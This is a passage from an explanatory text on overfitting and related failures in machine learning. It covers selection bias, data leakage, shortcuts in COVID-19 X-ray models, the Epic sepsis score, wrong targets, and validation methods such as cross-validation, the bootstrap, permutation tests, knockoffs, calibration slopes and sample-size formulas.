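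Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, found this mistake behind several groups' claims that two or three genes were enough to classify tumours with almost no errors. One of the datasets had 62 colon samples, 40 from tumours and 22 from normal tissue, with 2,000 genes measured in each. Ambroise and McLachlan shuffled the labels "tumour" and "normal" among the samples 20 times, which destroyed any real connection with the genes. Each time, they eliminated genes step by step and calculated the cross-validated error in the usual way, without repeating the elimination in each round. The average error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with only eight. When they repeated the elimination within each round, the estimates rose to between 40% and 45%, close to what one would expect from guessing.

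With the true labels, the bias was smaller. On the colon samples, a different selection method appeared to reach an error of 6.5% with three genes, but the corrected figure was about 15%. On a leukaemia dataset, the correction raised the error from zero to about 5%. The two types of leukaemia are easy to tell apart, so much of what the search found there was presumably real. Because the size of the bias depends on how much signal there is, one can't correct a published figure by a standard amount. Ambroise and McLachlan also note that the genes selected in different rounds overlap little, which is a reason not to read much into any one list.

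Researchers still make the mistake of selecting features using the full dataset, including the data held out for testing. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) examines models that detect Parkinson's disease, including some that use gene activity in blood. Picking the 50 measurements that best separated patients from controls in the full dataset gave an AUC of 0.998, while picking them within each training portion gave 0.711. Selecting features by outcome can still help when it is confined to the training data. It produced AUCs between 0.71 and 0.80, while a model given the 1,000 most variable measurements did no better than chance.

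Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman allow features to be selected before cross-validation only if the selection ignores the outcomes, for example by keeping the features that vary most. This caused no inflation in the Parkinson's data, but *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes that it is safe in general. Repeating every step inside the cross-validation avoids this possible bias.

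### Random features as a baseline

A search through thousands of features can turn up nonsense, so it seems natural to compare its results with those from randomly chosen features. Neekhra, Gupta and Chakrabarti (2025), in *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets*, did this on 30 datasets, most of them measurements of gene activity in cancer. They trained random forests on random sets of 1 to 2,000 features, drawing 20 sets of each size, and compared them with forests trained on every feature. By their count, a small random set matched the full set on 28 of the 30 datasets. They conclude that "any arbitrary set of features is as good as any other".

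The count favours the random sets because it includes 13 datasets on which they only came within 5% of the full set's AUC, as well as the 15 on which they equalled or beat it. Neekhra and colleagues also tried 83 set sizes, which gave the random sets many chances to come close. Many of the test sets were tiny. A fifth of the 62 colon samples is about a dozen people, so one more error changes the accuracy by about eight percentage points. In a stronger test, they trained on one lung cancer study and tested on another. By AUC, 200 random genes did about as well as the full set of more than 54,000, but no random set did as well by accuracy.

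Besides, matching the full set says little about feature selection, because a good selection might beat both. For six published selections, Neekhra and colleagues made the direct comparison. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with the better of their two ensembles of random sets in the last column:

| Data | Features selected | Published selection | Single random set | Best random ensemble |
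|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lung cancers | 500 | 94.2 | 93.5 | 95.4 |
| Many cancers | 50 | 95.6 | 87.2 | 95.0 |
| Leukaemia | 35 | 86.0 | 79.0 | 91.4 |
| Leukaemia | 51 | 98.6 | 86.0 | 93.0 |
| Leukaemia | 51 | 99.4 | 86.0 | 96.0 |
| Lung cancer | 5 | 67.9 | 58.6 | 73.3 |

Single random sets did worse than the published selection in every row, by more than eight points on average, so the choice of features matters, at least when the sets are small. The ensembles closed much of the gap and scored higher than the published selection in three rows. However, each ensemble had the benefit of averaging nine models with different random sets, which the published selections did not, and some of those sets were much larger than the published selection (222 features against five in the last row). On the other hand, the published selections' scores may be too high, because their features were chosen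 using the same datasets that Neekhra and colleagues used for the comparison. Some of the test samples had probably been used to choose the features, which is the bias that Ambroise and McLachlan described.

A random set of genes that predicts well is also very different from the useless features at the start of this section, which would have an AUC of about 0.5 on new cases. If random genes do much better than that, they must contain signal, probably because the signal is spread over a great many genes. Neekhra and colleagues also suspect this.

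Suppose that one underlying quantity drives the outcome, and that each of thousands of genes has a correlation of 0.3 with it and is otherwise independent noise. The average of five random genes then has a correlation of 0.58 with the underlying quantity, compared with 0.91 for 50 genes and 0.98 for 200. Almost any 200 genes would be enough, and adding thousands more would hardly help. With only five genes, though, choosing the least noisy ones would help. This fits the table fairly well, since random sets came closest to the published selection in the row with the largest sets.

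### Random genes and breast cancer

Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) identified such an underlying quantity in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*. A signature is a set of genes whose combined activity serves as a marker. Researchers had often argued that a biological process matters in human cancer because its signature predicted which patients would survive. Venet and colleagues tested three signatures with no apparent connection to cancer: the effect of laughter after a meal, the location of skin cells on the body, and social defeat in mice. All three were significantly associated with survival among 295 breast cancer patients.

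They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of genes of the same size. Only 18 of the 47 did better than 95% of their random counterparts, and 11 did worse than the median one. Over 90% of the random sets with more than 100 genes were significant at the 5% level.

Multiple comparisons can't explain this result. If the genes were unrelated to survival, about 5% of them would pass a test at the 5% level, but 26% did, and 17% were still significant after correction for the number of tests. Venet and colleagues traced most of the association to how fast the tumour cells were dividing. They built an index from 131 genes whose activity rises and falls with a known marker of cell division in healthy tissue. More than half of all the genes measured in the tumours were correlated with the index, and adjusting for it removed most of the association between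 the signatures and survival. The association remained when they instead adjusted for a version of the index with its values shuffled among patients.

The signatures were thus good evidence about survival, but they did little to support the explanations attached to them. Venet and colleagues compare this to the number of television sets per household, which correlates with life expectancy because both are higher in richer countries. They stress that their result does not bear on whether a signature is clinically useful. A model built on the laughter genes would not necessarily be overfitting, even if its features seem irrelevant to survival.

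*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, a paper defending one particular signature, objects that the three odd signatures had fairly weak effects and that Venet and colleagues tested them on only one group of patients. Testing on several independent groups should distinguish signatures with a real biological basis from those that predict survival in one group by chance. The paper describes using a program to optimise signatures on one group of patients. With some of these signatures, the risk in one half of the patients appeared to be over 20 times that in the other, but the same signatures were of no use in other groups.

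That is the right test, but the main finding largely passes it. Venet and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second group of nearly 400 patients, where only about 30% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random sets. A later paper, *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer*, searches 48,000 of the successful random sets for useful genes.

Breast cancer may be unusual in this respect. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes a similar check with over five million random signatures. Only 1,138, fewer than one in 4,000, were significant in each of three groups of patients, and none of those was significant in a fourth. When random signatures perform this badly, a selected signature that keeps predicting outcome in new groups reflects something specific. A modeller can't know which situation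 applies without running the random baseline.

### Choices that nobody records

A program ran the searches described so far and could repeat them inside each round of cross-validation. Analysts also search by hand. Suppose the lender's analyst tries every combination of two definitions of default, three ways of filling in missing incomes, four starting dates for the old loans and five types of model, for a total of 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120 analyses. If all 120 models made random predictions, and their results were independent, the best would still get about 59% of 200 evenly divided test cases right. Analyses of the same loans overlap heavily, so luck would add less than this, but an analyst who reports only the best result will still overstate that model's accuracy.

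An analyst can produce a false finding without intending to mislead anyone. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning* that a score used to choose between procedures is part of the selection, so a test set that guides repeated decisions no longer gives a fair estimate. In the lung cancer comparison, random genes looked as good as the full set by AUC but worse by accuracy. Neekhra and colleagues published both results. If they had published only the AUC result, readers could not have learned from the paper that the random genes were less accurate.

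Nested cross-validation can't fix this unless the analyst writes the choices down as rules that a program can repeat. Analysts make many of these choices after glancing at a chart, or because an earlier result looked wrong. Babyak (2004) therefore recommends specifying as much of the model as possible in advance, including the features, but the analyst has to know enough to do so. Freedman (1997), who also described the paradox, complained that social scientists often have only vague ideas about which variables matter, and choose the form of their equations for convenience or out of habit.

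An expert who shortens the list of features before seeing any outcomes reduces the search without biasing the performance estimate upward. If the expert removes odd-looking features after seeing the results, that is another round of selection on the same data, and the next test needs new cases. A reviewer of the finished model would want to know how many features and analyses the analyst tried before it, but the model's weights don't contain that number, and the analyst may never have counted.

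## Failures that resemble overfitting: leakage, shortcuts, changed populations and wrong targets

A model can do well in development and badly in use even if it has fitted hardly any noise. Leakage, shortcuts, changed populations and wrong targets all have this effect, and people sometimes call them overfitting too. Each of them could happen to the lender:

- In leakage, information enters training or testing that would not be available when someone makes a real prediction. The old loan files might have a column that counts letters from the debt collectors, who write only after a borrower has stopped paying.
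- A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the collected data for a reason that does not hold where the lender uses the model. If the defaulted loans came from one branch's archive and the repaid loans from another's, the branches' different date formats would predict default perfectly.
- A changed population differs from the training cases in a way that affects the predictions. If the lender starts lending to students, most of them will have no missed payments simply because they have never had a loan.
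- A wrong target is a recorded outcome that differs from what the decision is about. The lender may want to know who can afford a loan, but its files show only who repaid, and some people repay by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate.

Suppose 90% of the defaulters in the old files received at least one letter, as did 2% of the people who repaid. A model using only the letter column has an AUC of 0.94 on the training data and would have about the same on old loans held back for testing. No new applicant has received a letter yet, so the model's AUC on new applicants is 0.50. This isn't overfitting, because the link between letters and default is real and would appear again in another thousand old loans.

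The table compares the five failures. An ordinary held-out test here means a test on a random part of the same dataset.

| Failure | Does an ordinary held-out test reveal it? | Do more cases of the same kind cure it? | What knowledge would expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Yes, if nobody used the test cases to build or choose the model | Usually | How many features and analyses the modeller tried, and on how many cases |
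| Leakage | Not if the test cases contain the leak too | Usually not | When and how each value got into the data |
| Shortcut | No | No | Where the cases came from, and what real signs of the outcome look like |
| Changed population | No | No, it takes cases from the new population | How the new people, place or period differ from the old |
| Wrong target | No | No | What the decision is for, and who records the outcome |

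A held-out test measures whether a pattern repeats in cases collected in the same way. The patterns in the last four rows often do repeat, so the test confirms them. Someone who knows when the debt collectors write their letters could reject that column without any test, so domain knowledge can help here in a way that it mostly can't with overfitting. But real failures often belong to more than one row, and experts don't always anticipate them.

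### Leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes eight types of leakage. Four come from poor separation of training and test data. A researcher may have no test set, prepare the two sets together, select features using both (as in the tumour studies with almost no errors), or have the same case in both. Duplicates can arise when a researcher copies rare cases to balance the data before splitting it. If each defaulted loan appears ten times and a random fifth of the rows go into the test set, almost every defaulted loan in the test set will have a copy in the training data.

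Another type is the illegitimate feature, like the collectors' letters. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that predicted high blood pressure from features that included drugs for high blood pressure. They don't divide this type any further, because whether a feature is legitimate depends on the problem and takes domain knowledge to judge.

The last three types concern test sets that do not match the claim. Test data may come from an earlier date than the training data, so the model predicts the past from the future. Test cases may be related to training cases, as in a study of tissue images that put different images of the same patient in both sets but made a claim about new patients. The doubt about the tuberculosis trees was also of this kind. The test set may also be a biased sample, as in an autism study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. This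 is a broad use of "leakage", because having no test set just hides ordinary overfitting, and a biased sample is close to a changed population.

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers that documented leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies in total. They call this a lower bound because they did not search systematically and most of the 22 papers had checked only the text of the studies, not the code. The count shows that leakage is widespread, but not what share of all studies have it.

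Kapoor and Narayanan's own reanalysis better shows how much leakage can matter. Political scientists had begun to predict civil wars with complex models such as random forests, and several papers reported that these did far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan started with 124 papers and selected the 12 that predicted civil war, used separate test data and shared their complete code and data. They found errors in four, the same four that claimed complex models did better.

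One of the four papers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two had reused a filled-in dataset incorrectly, and the fourth had used stand-ins for the outcome as features. If a program estimates a country's missing income from similar countries, and having a civil war counts towards similarity, the estimated income carries information about the outcome that a flexible model can use. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, the difference in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

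The reanalysis also showed that nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when comparing models. One had a test set with only 11 outbreaks of civil war, so its AUC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a model review to prevent leakage, in which researchers answer 21 questions about how they separated their data, why each feature is legitimate and whether the test set matches the claim. They report that answering the questions would have exposed all the errors in the four papers, though they already knew about the errors when they tried this. A reviewer can't verify the answers without the code and data, and anyone who doesn't know much about machine learning may miss subtle leaks.

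### Shortcuts

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups announced neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined how such models worked, using a dataset built in the same way as those of the earlier groups. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific publications and from websites, while the 112,120 negative images all came from one American hospital. A model could therefore score perfectly by recognising where an image came from, without detecting any disease.

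The models did well on held-out images from this dataset, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues considered whether the size of the network or the way the Spanish images were labelled could explain the drop. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on 1,024 extracted features, had the same problem, so the size of the network was not the cause. The Spanish patients had tested positive in a laboratory and might have had no visible signs of the disease, but the gap remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen such signs in it.

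DeGrave and colleagues mapped the parts of each image that most influenced the models' predictions. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges, the diaphragm and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. When the researchers swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image, the model's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. At most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect on either image. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the odds.

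A radiologist would know that a marker has nothing to do with COVID-19, but would first have to find out that the model was using it. Janizek, quoted by the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the work was done, warned that such a system may appear to work well on a few X-rays and that the problems only become clear over many images. This makes case review difficult, because someone checking one prediction sees a plausible answer and a normal-looking X-ray.

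Models trained on a dataset whose positive and negative images came from the same Spanish region also did well on held-out images and badly on images from elsewhere, although DeGrave and colleagues had expected that dataset to offer fewer shortcuts. Testing in a new hospital can also miss shortcuts that work there. For example, the networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets, so if more men than women had the disease in both places, a model could use sex to predict it without detecting lung damage. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the models' performance.

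These models probably did little harm. According to the Allen School, DeGrave thought it safe to assume that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because hospitals diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) mentions a systematic review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models. The paper names shortcuts as a major reason.

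Later work has looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a model on them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes programs that each test one irrelevant property, such as an image's sharpness or contrast. If a program can use that property to separate the positive from the negative cases, the property is a possible shortcut. The programs could do this in COVIDx, a popular dataset put together by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This is some evidence that domain knowledge helps during data collection, although these programs can find only the shortcuts that somebody thought to look for. The 2025 paper offers software that automatically checks large collections of X-rays and picks out a subset for people to review. It also notes that shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19 or to particular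 types of model, and that adding data does not necessarily help.

Some shortcuts are medically meaningful but of little use for diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) discusses models that detect a collapsed lung partly by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. They perform worse on images without drains, where a diagnosis would be most useful. The paper calls this "overfitting on shortcuts", but a model that relies on drains would keep doing well on new images from the same hospital, as long as doctors there kept inserting drains before the X-ray.

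### Changed populations and the Epic sepsis score

A model can lose accuracy in a new population even if its features are all legitimate and its weights were right for the old one. Models of treatment response in schizophrenia, for instance, have failed when moved from one clinical trial to another. Sometimes the populations differ only in how common the outcome is. Suppose a score catches 60% of the patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 7.1% of patients have the disease, 31% of the score's alerts will be correct, but if 2.2% have it, only 12% will be.

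A recent study tested a widely used sepsis risk score at four American health systems with different rates of sepsis. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released the first version of the score in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The score is a penalised logistic regression, developed on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News. With that many cases, fitting noise is unlikely to cause a large loss of accuracy. In least squares, even 1,000 features would make the training error understate the error on new cases from the same population by only about 0.5% of the noise variance.

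Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction score. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the score on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The score raised an alert for 6,971 stays, of which about 12% involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that other independent tests of the score's first version gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

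These tests used different definitions of sepsis, so the whole range can't be attributed to differences in population. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 hospital visits at the four health systems. They ran the first version of the model at every site with one definition of sepsis, and its AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The weights were the same, so the differences must come from the patients and from how the hospitals treat them and record their data.

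The 2026 study mainly covers the second version, an ensemble of boosted trees that Epic released in 2022 and that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for it, and the four systems measured 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. This time the independent figures support the developer's. All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients beforehand, which may partly explain the result, and the study doesn't show how the model would have performed without that adjustment.

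The second version still behaves differently from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis patients, one system had to raise alerts at a score of 14 and another at 37. Performance was weaker at the two large referral hospitals, where patients were more complex and developed sepsis later. At the 60% setting, 13% to 26% of flagged patients turned out to have sepsis. The AUCs also exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these were 30% of sepsis patients.

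Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients. That may be practical for a large health system, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Wrong targets

The first sepsis score also had a problem with its target. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The score therefore predicted whether and when doctors would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team arrived at 0.63 by using a clinical definition instead and removing scores from patients flagged only after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. The two analyses measured the same score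 against different outcomes, and a held-out test on more billing data would have supported Epic's figure.

Antibiotics were also among the first version's features. An order for antibiotics is available in real time, so using it isn't leakage in the strict sense, but an alert based on it warns doctors of something they already suspect. In a later test, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the score did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients received treatments or medical tests. The second version did much better. In the 2026 study, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. Its target is still imperfect, because the study's definition of sepsis requires antibiotics and a culture of body fluid, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated doesn't count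 as a case.

Treatment can also distort a target. A pneumonia model learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma because hospitals gave them more intensive care. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) discusses an algorithm that used health costs as a measure of health needs. Care for Black patients in the United States often costs less than care for white patients with similar needs, so the algorithm could give priority to healthier white patients over sicker Black ones even if its cost predictions were excellent.

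De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly study child abuse and neglect hotlines. A call worker decides whether a report needs an investigation, with help from a model that predicts whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home. Removal is a sign of serious risk, but there are other ways to help a child at risk, and a visit from a social worker may reduce the danger.

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 reports concern a child at risk, and that 50 of these children are later removed. A model that predicts removal perfectly has an AUC of 1 on any held-out test of removals. If it ranks the other 950 reports randomly, its AUC for finding children at risk is only 0.625. In practice it would do somewhat better, since many features that predict removal also indicate other kinds of risk, but the test on removals would not measure that improvement.

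The call workers' past decisions contain some of the missing information. If nearly all of them would investigate a certain type of report, they may be seeing a risk that the removal records don't show. Only one worker handles each report, however, so nobody can check directly whether others would have agreed. De-Arteaga and colleagues get around this in four steps:

1. They fit a model that predicts the workers' decisions from the features of each report.
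2. They keep the reports for which it predicts one decision with high probability, such as 95%.
3. They estimate how each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more, and discard reports where the prediction depends on only one or a few workers. This matters because someone on night shifts may see quite different reports from everyone else.
4. They train the final model on the workers' decisions for the remaining reports and on the recorded outcomes for all others.

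Using the workers' decisions also helps with reports that workers always screen out, for which the data contain no investigation outcome. In real hotline data, De-Arteaga and colleagues found reports that workers treated as high risk but a model that predicted removals did not. Their method made predictions for these reports significantly more precise.

The method assumes that experts who agree are right, but they may share a mistaken belief or a prejudice. The recorded outcomes can't show whether they do, because the experts were consulted due to doubts about those outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing the results across demographic groups to look for warning signs, but they say that this is not conclusive and that deciding whether to trust the experts' agreement requires knowledge of the field.

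## How overfitting is detected with data

A test for overfitting needs data that the fitting procedure has not already used, either cases that played no part in building the model or data that the analyst knows contain no real pattern. Training error cannot reveal overfitting, and looking at the weights rarely does.

### Cases the model has not seen

In the simplest test, the lender holds out a random fifth of its old loans, builds the model on the rest, and measures the model's error on the held-out loans. To show that the model overfits, the lender also needs a simpler model, fitted to the same training loans, that has a lower error on the held-out loans.

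The precision of this test depends on the number of held-out cases. If a model classifies 70 of 100 correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 61% to 79%. With 700 of 1,000 correct, it runs from 67% to 73%. Comparisons between two models can be just as uncertain, because only the cases on which they disagree affect the result. If they disagree on 20 of 100 cases, and one model is right on 12 of those and the other on 8, the first leads by four percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.5. Holding out more cases makes the test more precise but leaves fewer for training.

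Cross-validation avoids this by testing on every case once, but it doesn't measure the error of one particular model. With ten groups, it averages the errors of ten models, each fitted to 90% of the cases and usually slightly worse than a final model fitted to all of them. In the earlier example with ten real features and 100 cases, the expected error on new cases was 1.11. Ten-fold cross-validation would give 1.13 on average, and two-fold, which fits each model to only 50 cases, would give 1.26.

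Repeating cross-validation with new random groups averages out the effect of how the cases were divided, but every repeat uses the same cases, so the result still depends on which cases were sampled. The 100 scores from ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation are therefore much weaker evidence than scores from 100 separate datasets.

If an analyst uses cross-validation to choose a penalty and then reports the best score, that score will be slightly too good. Nested cross-validation avoids this by running a second cross-validation inside each training portion to choose the penalty, then testing that choice on the group left out. With 400 settings and ten groups at both levels, this takes about 40,000 fits. Nested cross-validation gives a nearly fair estimate of how the whole procedure performs on cases from the same source, provided every step that uses the outcomes happens inside the nested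 procedure.

The rounds also show whether the procedure keeps choosing the same features. Sanyal and Prempeh (2026), in *Structured Screen-and-Select for Ultra-High-Dimensional Variable Selection*, predicted survival in ovarian cancer from gene activity and clinical variables, and no gene was selected in all five rounds. This makes any one list of genes doubtful, but it doesn't prove the predictions are bad, since many correlated genes may carry the same signal. They measured performance with the C-index, roughly the share of pairs of patients whose order of death the model gets right. One method had the best C-index in cross-validation (0.640), but another had the best on a separate group of patients (0.672). Cross-validation is better at estimating roughly how well a method works than at ranking methods that perform about equally well.

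### The bootstrap estimate of optimism

The bootstrap uses all of the cases to build the model and estimates the optimism separately:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the training cases, at random and with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. Repeat the entire model-building procedure on this sample, including any feature selection.
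3. Measure the new model's performance on the sample and on the original cases, and take the difference.
4. Do this a few hundred times, and subtract the average difference from the original model's performance on its training data.

Suppose the model has an AUC of 0.80 on its training data. If the resampled models average 0.82 on their own samples and 0.76 on the original cases, the estimated optimism is 0.06 and the corrected AUC is 0.74.

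This works well for a regression with a moderate number of features. It can fail badly for models that fit their training data exactly, because each new model has already trained on most of the original cases it is scored on in the third step. For example, a nearest-neighbour model with k = 1 has a true error of 50% when outcomes are decided by coin tosses. Each resampled model makes no errors on the 63% of original cases it trained on and is wrong on half of the other 37%, so the bootstrap estimate of the error is only about 18%. Scoring each model only on the cases its sample left out avoids the problem.

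### Shuffled outcomes and planted features

The analyst can also run a permutation test, in which a program shuffles the outcomes among the cases to destroy the signal, repeats the whole procedure, and records the score. If 9 of 999 shuffled datasets give a score at least as good as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01.

A high score on shuffled data shows that the procedure is faulty, as it did for the tumour classifiers whose genes had been selected outside the cross-validation. But a low p-value only shows that the model has found some relationship. *Structural imaging predictors of ketamine response in treatment-resistant depression* tested a model on patients from other sites and found a balanced accuracy of 60.0%, with a p-value of 0.01. The model correctly identified 66.7% of the patients who responded to ketamine and 53.3% of those who did not. It is very likely better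 than guessing, but it would wrongly predict that the drug will work for almost half of the non-responders.

The paper also applied the model to patients who had received salt water instead of ketamine, where its balanced accuracy was 41.1%. This suggests that the model does not just predict who would get better without ketamine. Directly testing the difference in accuracy between the two groups would provide stronger evidence than showing that the model succeeds in one and fails in the other.

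Shuffling the outcomes tests the whole model. To test single features, an analyst can add columns of random numbers to the data, as Koka and colleagues do. In *When Features Beat Noise*, Sinha, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) add several such columns, draw bootstrap samples, fit a model to each, and compare each real feature's importance with that of the most important random column. They prove that if a useless feature is interchangeable with the l random columns, it beats all of them with probability 1/(l + 1), or one in six when there are five random columns.

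Two problems remain. First, bootstrap samples drawn from the same cases share the same coincidences, so a useless feature that beats the planted features in the full dataset will tend to beat them in most of the samples too, and these repeated results are not independent evidence. Second, a long list of features requires many planted ones. With 5,000 useless features and 99 planted ones, about 50 of the useless features will beat every planted feature.

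A planted column of random numbers is also unrelated to the other features, unlike most real ones. If income predicts repayment and the number of bank cards is only correlated with income, the number of cards will still look much more important than the random column. Knockoffs address this problem. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original but is built without using the outcome. If the original adds nothing to what the other features already contain, it is equally likely to look more or less important than its copy. The number of features that look clearly less important than their copies therefore estimates how many useless features look more important than theirs by the same margin.

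In the usual version of the method, the analyst lowers the required margin as long as (1 + clear losses)/(clear wins) stays below the chosen false discovery rate. At a rate of 10%, the method selects either no features or at least ten, so it is unsuitable for a short scorecard. Constructing good knockoffs also requires knowing how the features relate to each other, which is hard to learn from a small dataset.

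None of these methods would reject the debt collectors' letters from the lender's files, because the letters really are related to default.

### Predictions that are too extreme

A model that has fitted noise tends to make predictions that are too extreme, and the calibration slope measures this. For a logistic regression, the analyst takes the model's predictions for new cases, converts them to log-odds, and fits a second logistic regression with these log-odds as its only feature. The weight on that feature is the slope. A slope of 1 means the predictions are spread out about as much as they should be, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme.

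If the calibration slope is 0.5 and the model has no overall tendency to predict too high or too low, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a real risk of 75%, and a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to 25%. A prediction of 50% is correct. The AUC would not detect any of this. For an ordinary logistic regression, the slope on the training data is always 1, so the slope is informative only when it is measured on new cases or corrected with a bootstrap.

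A low slope can have causes other than overfitting. If the features matter less in a new hospital than in the old one, the slope there will fall below 1 even if the model fitted no noise. A low slope on held-out cases from the same source as the training data points to overfitting much more clearly.

### How many cases are enough

Some checks are possible before anyone fits a model. For decades the standard advice was to have ten events for each feature, where an event is a case with the rarer of the two outcomes. In *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) looked at the three well-known simulation studies behind this rule and found that they disagreed. One supported ten events per feature, another concluded that serious problems mostly occur with two to four, and the third found substantial problems even above ten.

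Part of the disagreement came from how the studies handled separation, which happens when some combination of features divides the two outcomes perfectly. Logistic regression then has no finite best weights. Researchers usually discarded such datasets, but these had the strongest associations, so dropping them changed the results.

Van Smeden and colleagues ran 465 scenarios, with 10,000 simulated datasets in each. In one set of scenarios, the weights were on average 8.4% too large with 6 to 10 events per feature, 4.8% too large with 12 to 18, and 2.9% too large with 20 to 30, with no abrupt change at 10. The bias also depended on the total number of cases, which the rule doesn't include, and a small penalty known as Firth's correction almost removed it. However, these simulations measured the accuracy of the weights, which is not quite the same as the accuracy of predictions.

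Newer methods start from the performance the analyst wants. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, describe the best-known one, which Riley and colleagues published in 2019. It asks for enough cases to meet three conditions. The expected calibration slope should be above 0.9, the model's R² should be only slightly lower on new cases than on the training data, and the dataset should give a precise estimate of the average risk. The first condition usually requires the most cases. For p candidate features, a target slope S and an expected R², it gives:

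n = p / ((S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S))

This R² is a version for yes-or-no outcomes (the Cox-Snell R²), which cannot exceed about 0.48 when 10% of cases have the outcome. With ten features, a target slope of 0.9 and a 10% outcome, the formula gives:

| Expected R² | Cases needed | Events | Events per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,750 | 175 | 17.5 |
| 0.10 | 850 | 85 | 8.5 |
| 0.20 | 398 | 40 | 4.0 |

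Weak signals need far more cases, because the same amount of fitted noise makes up a larger share of the predictions. If half of the cases had the outcome, an R² of 0.05 would still require 1,750 cases, or 87.5 events per feature. No fixed ratio of events to features works for all of these situations.

The formula assumes an unpenalised regression and a good guess at R², and Shamsutdinova and colleagues report that such formulas can give too small a sample size. They also point out that when the sample size is chosen so that models reach the target on average, many individual models still fall below it. They prefer a sample size at which, say, 80% of the models researchers might develop would reach the target. Their software estimates this size by simulation, which takes longer and depends on how realistic the simulated data are.

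People still use the old rule and sometimes misapply it. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* planned for ten patients per variable instead of ten events. Only 18 of its 115 patients had the outcome, so its six-variable model had about three events per variable. The paper acknowledges this and presents the model as exploratory.

### Five schizophrenia trials

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) applied several of these tests to the same problem, predicting which patients with schizophrenia would improve within four weeks of starting a trial of antipsychotic medication. The data came from five international trials that used the same symptom scale and collected similar information at the start. One trial enrolled adults in their first episode, two enrolled adults with chronic schizophrenia, one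 enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers. Of the 1,962 patients, 1,513 had the necessary four-week data.

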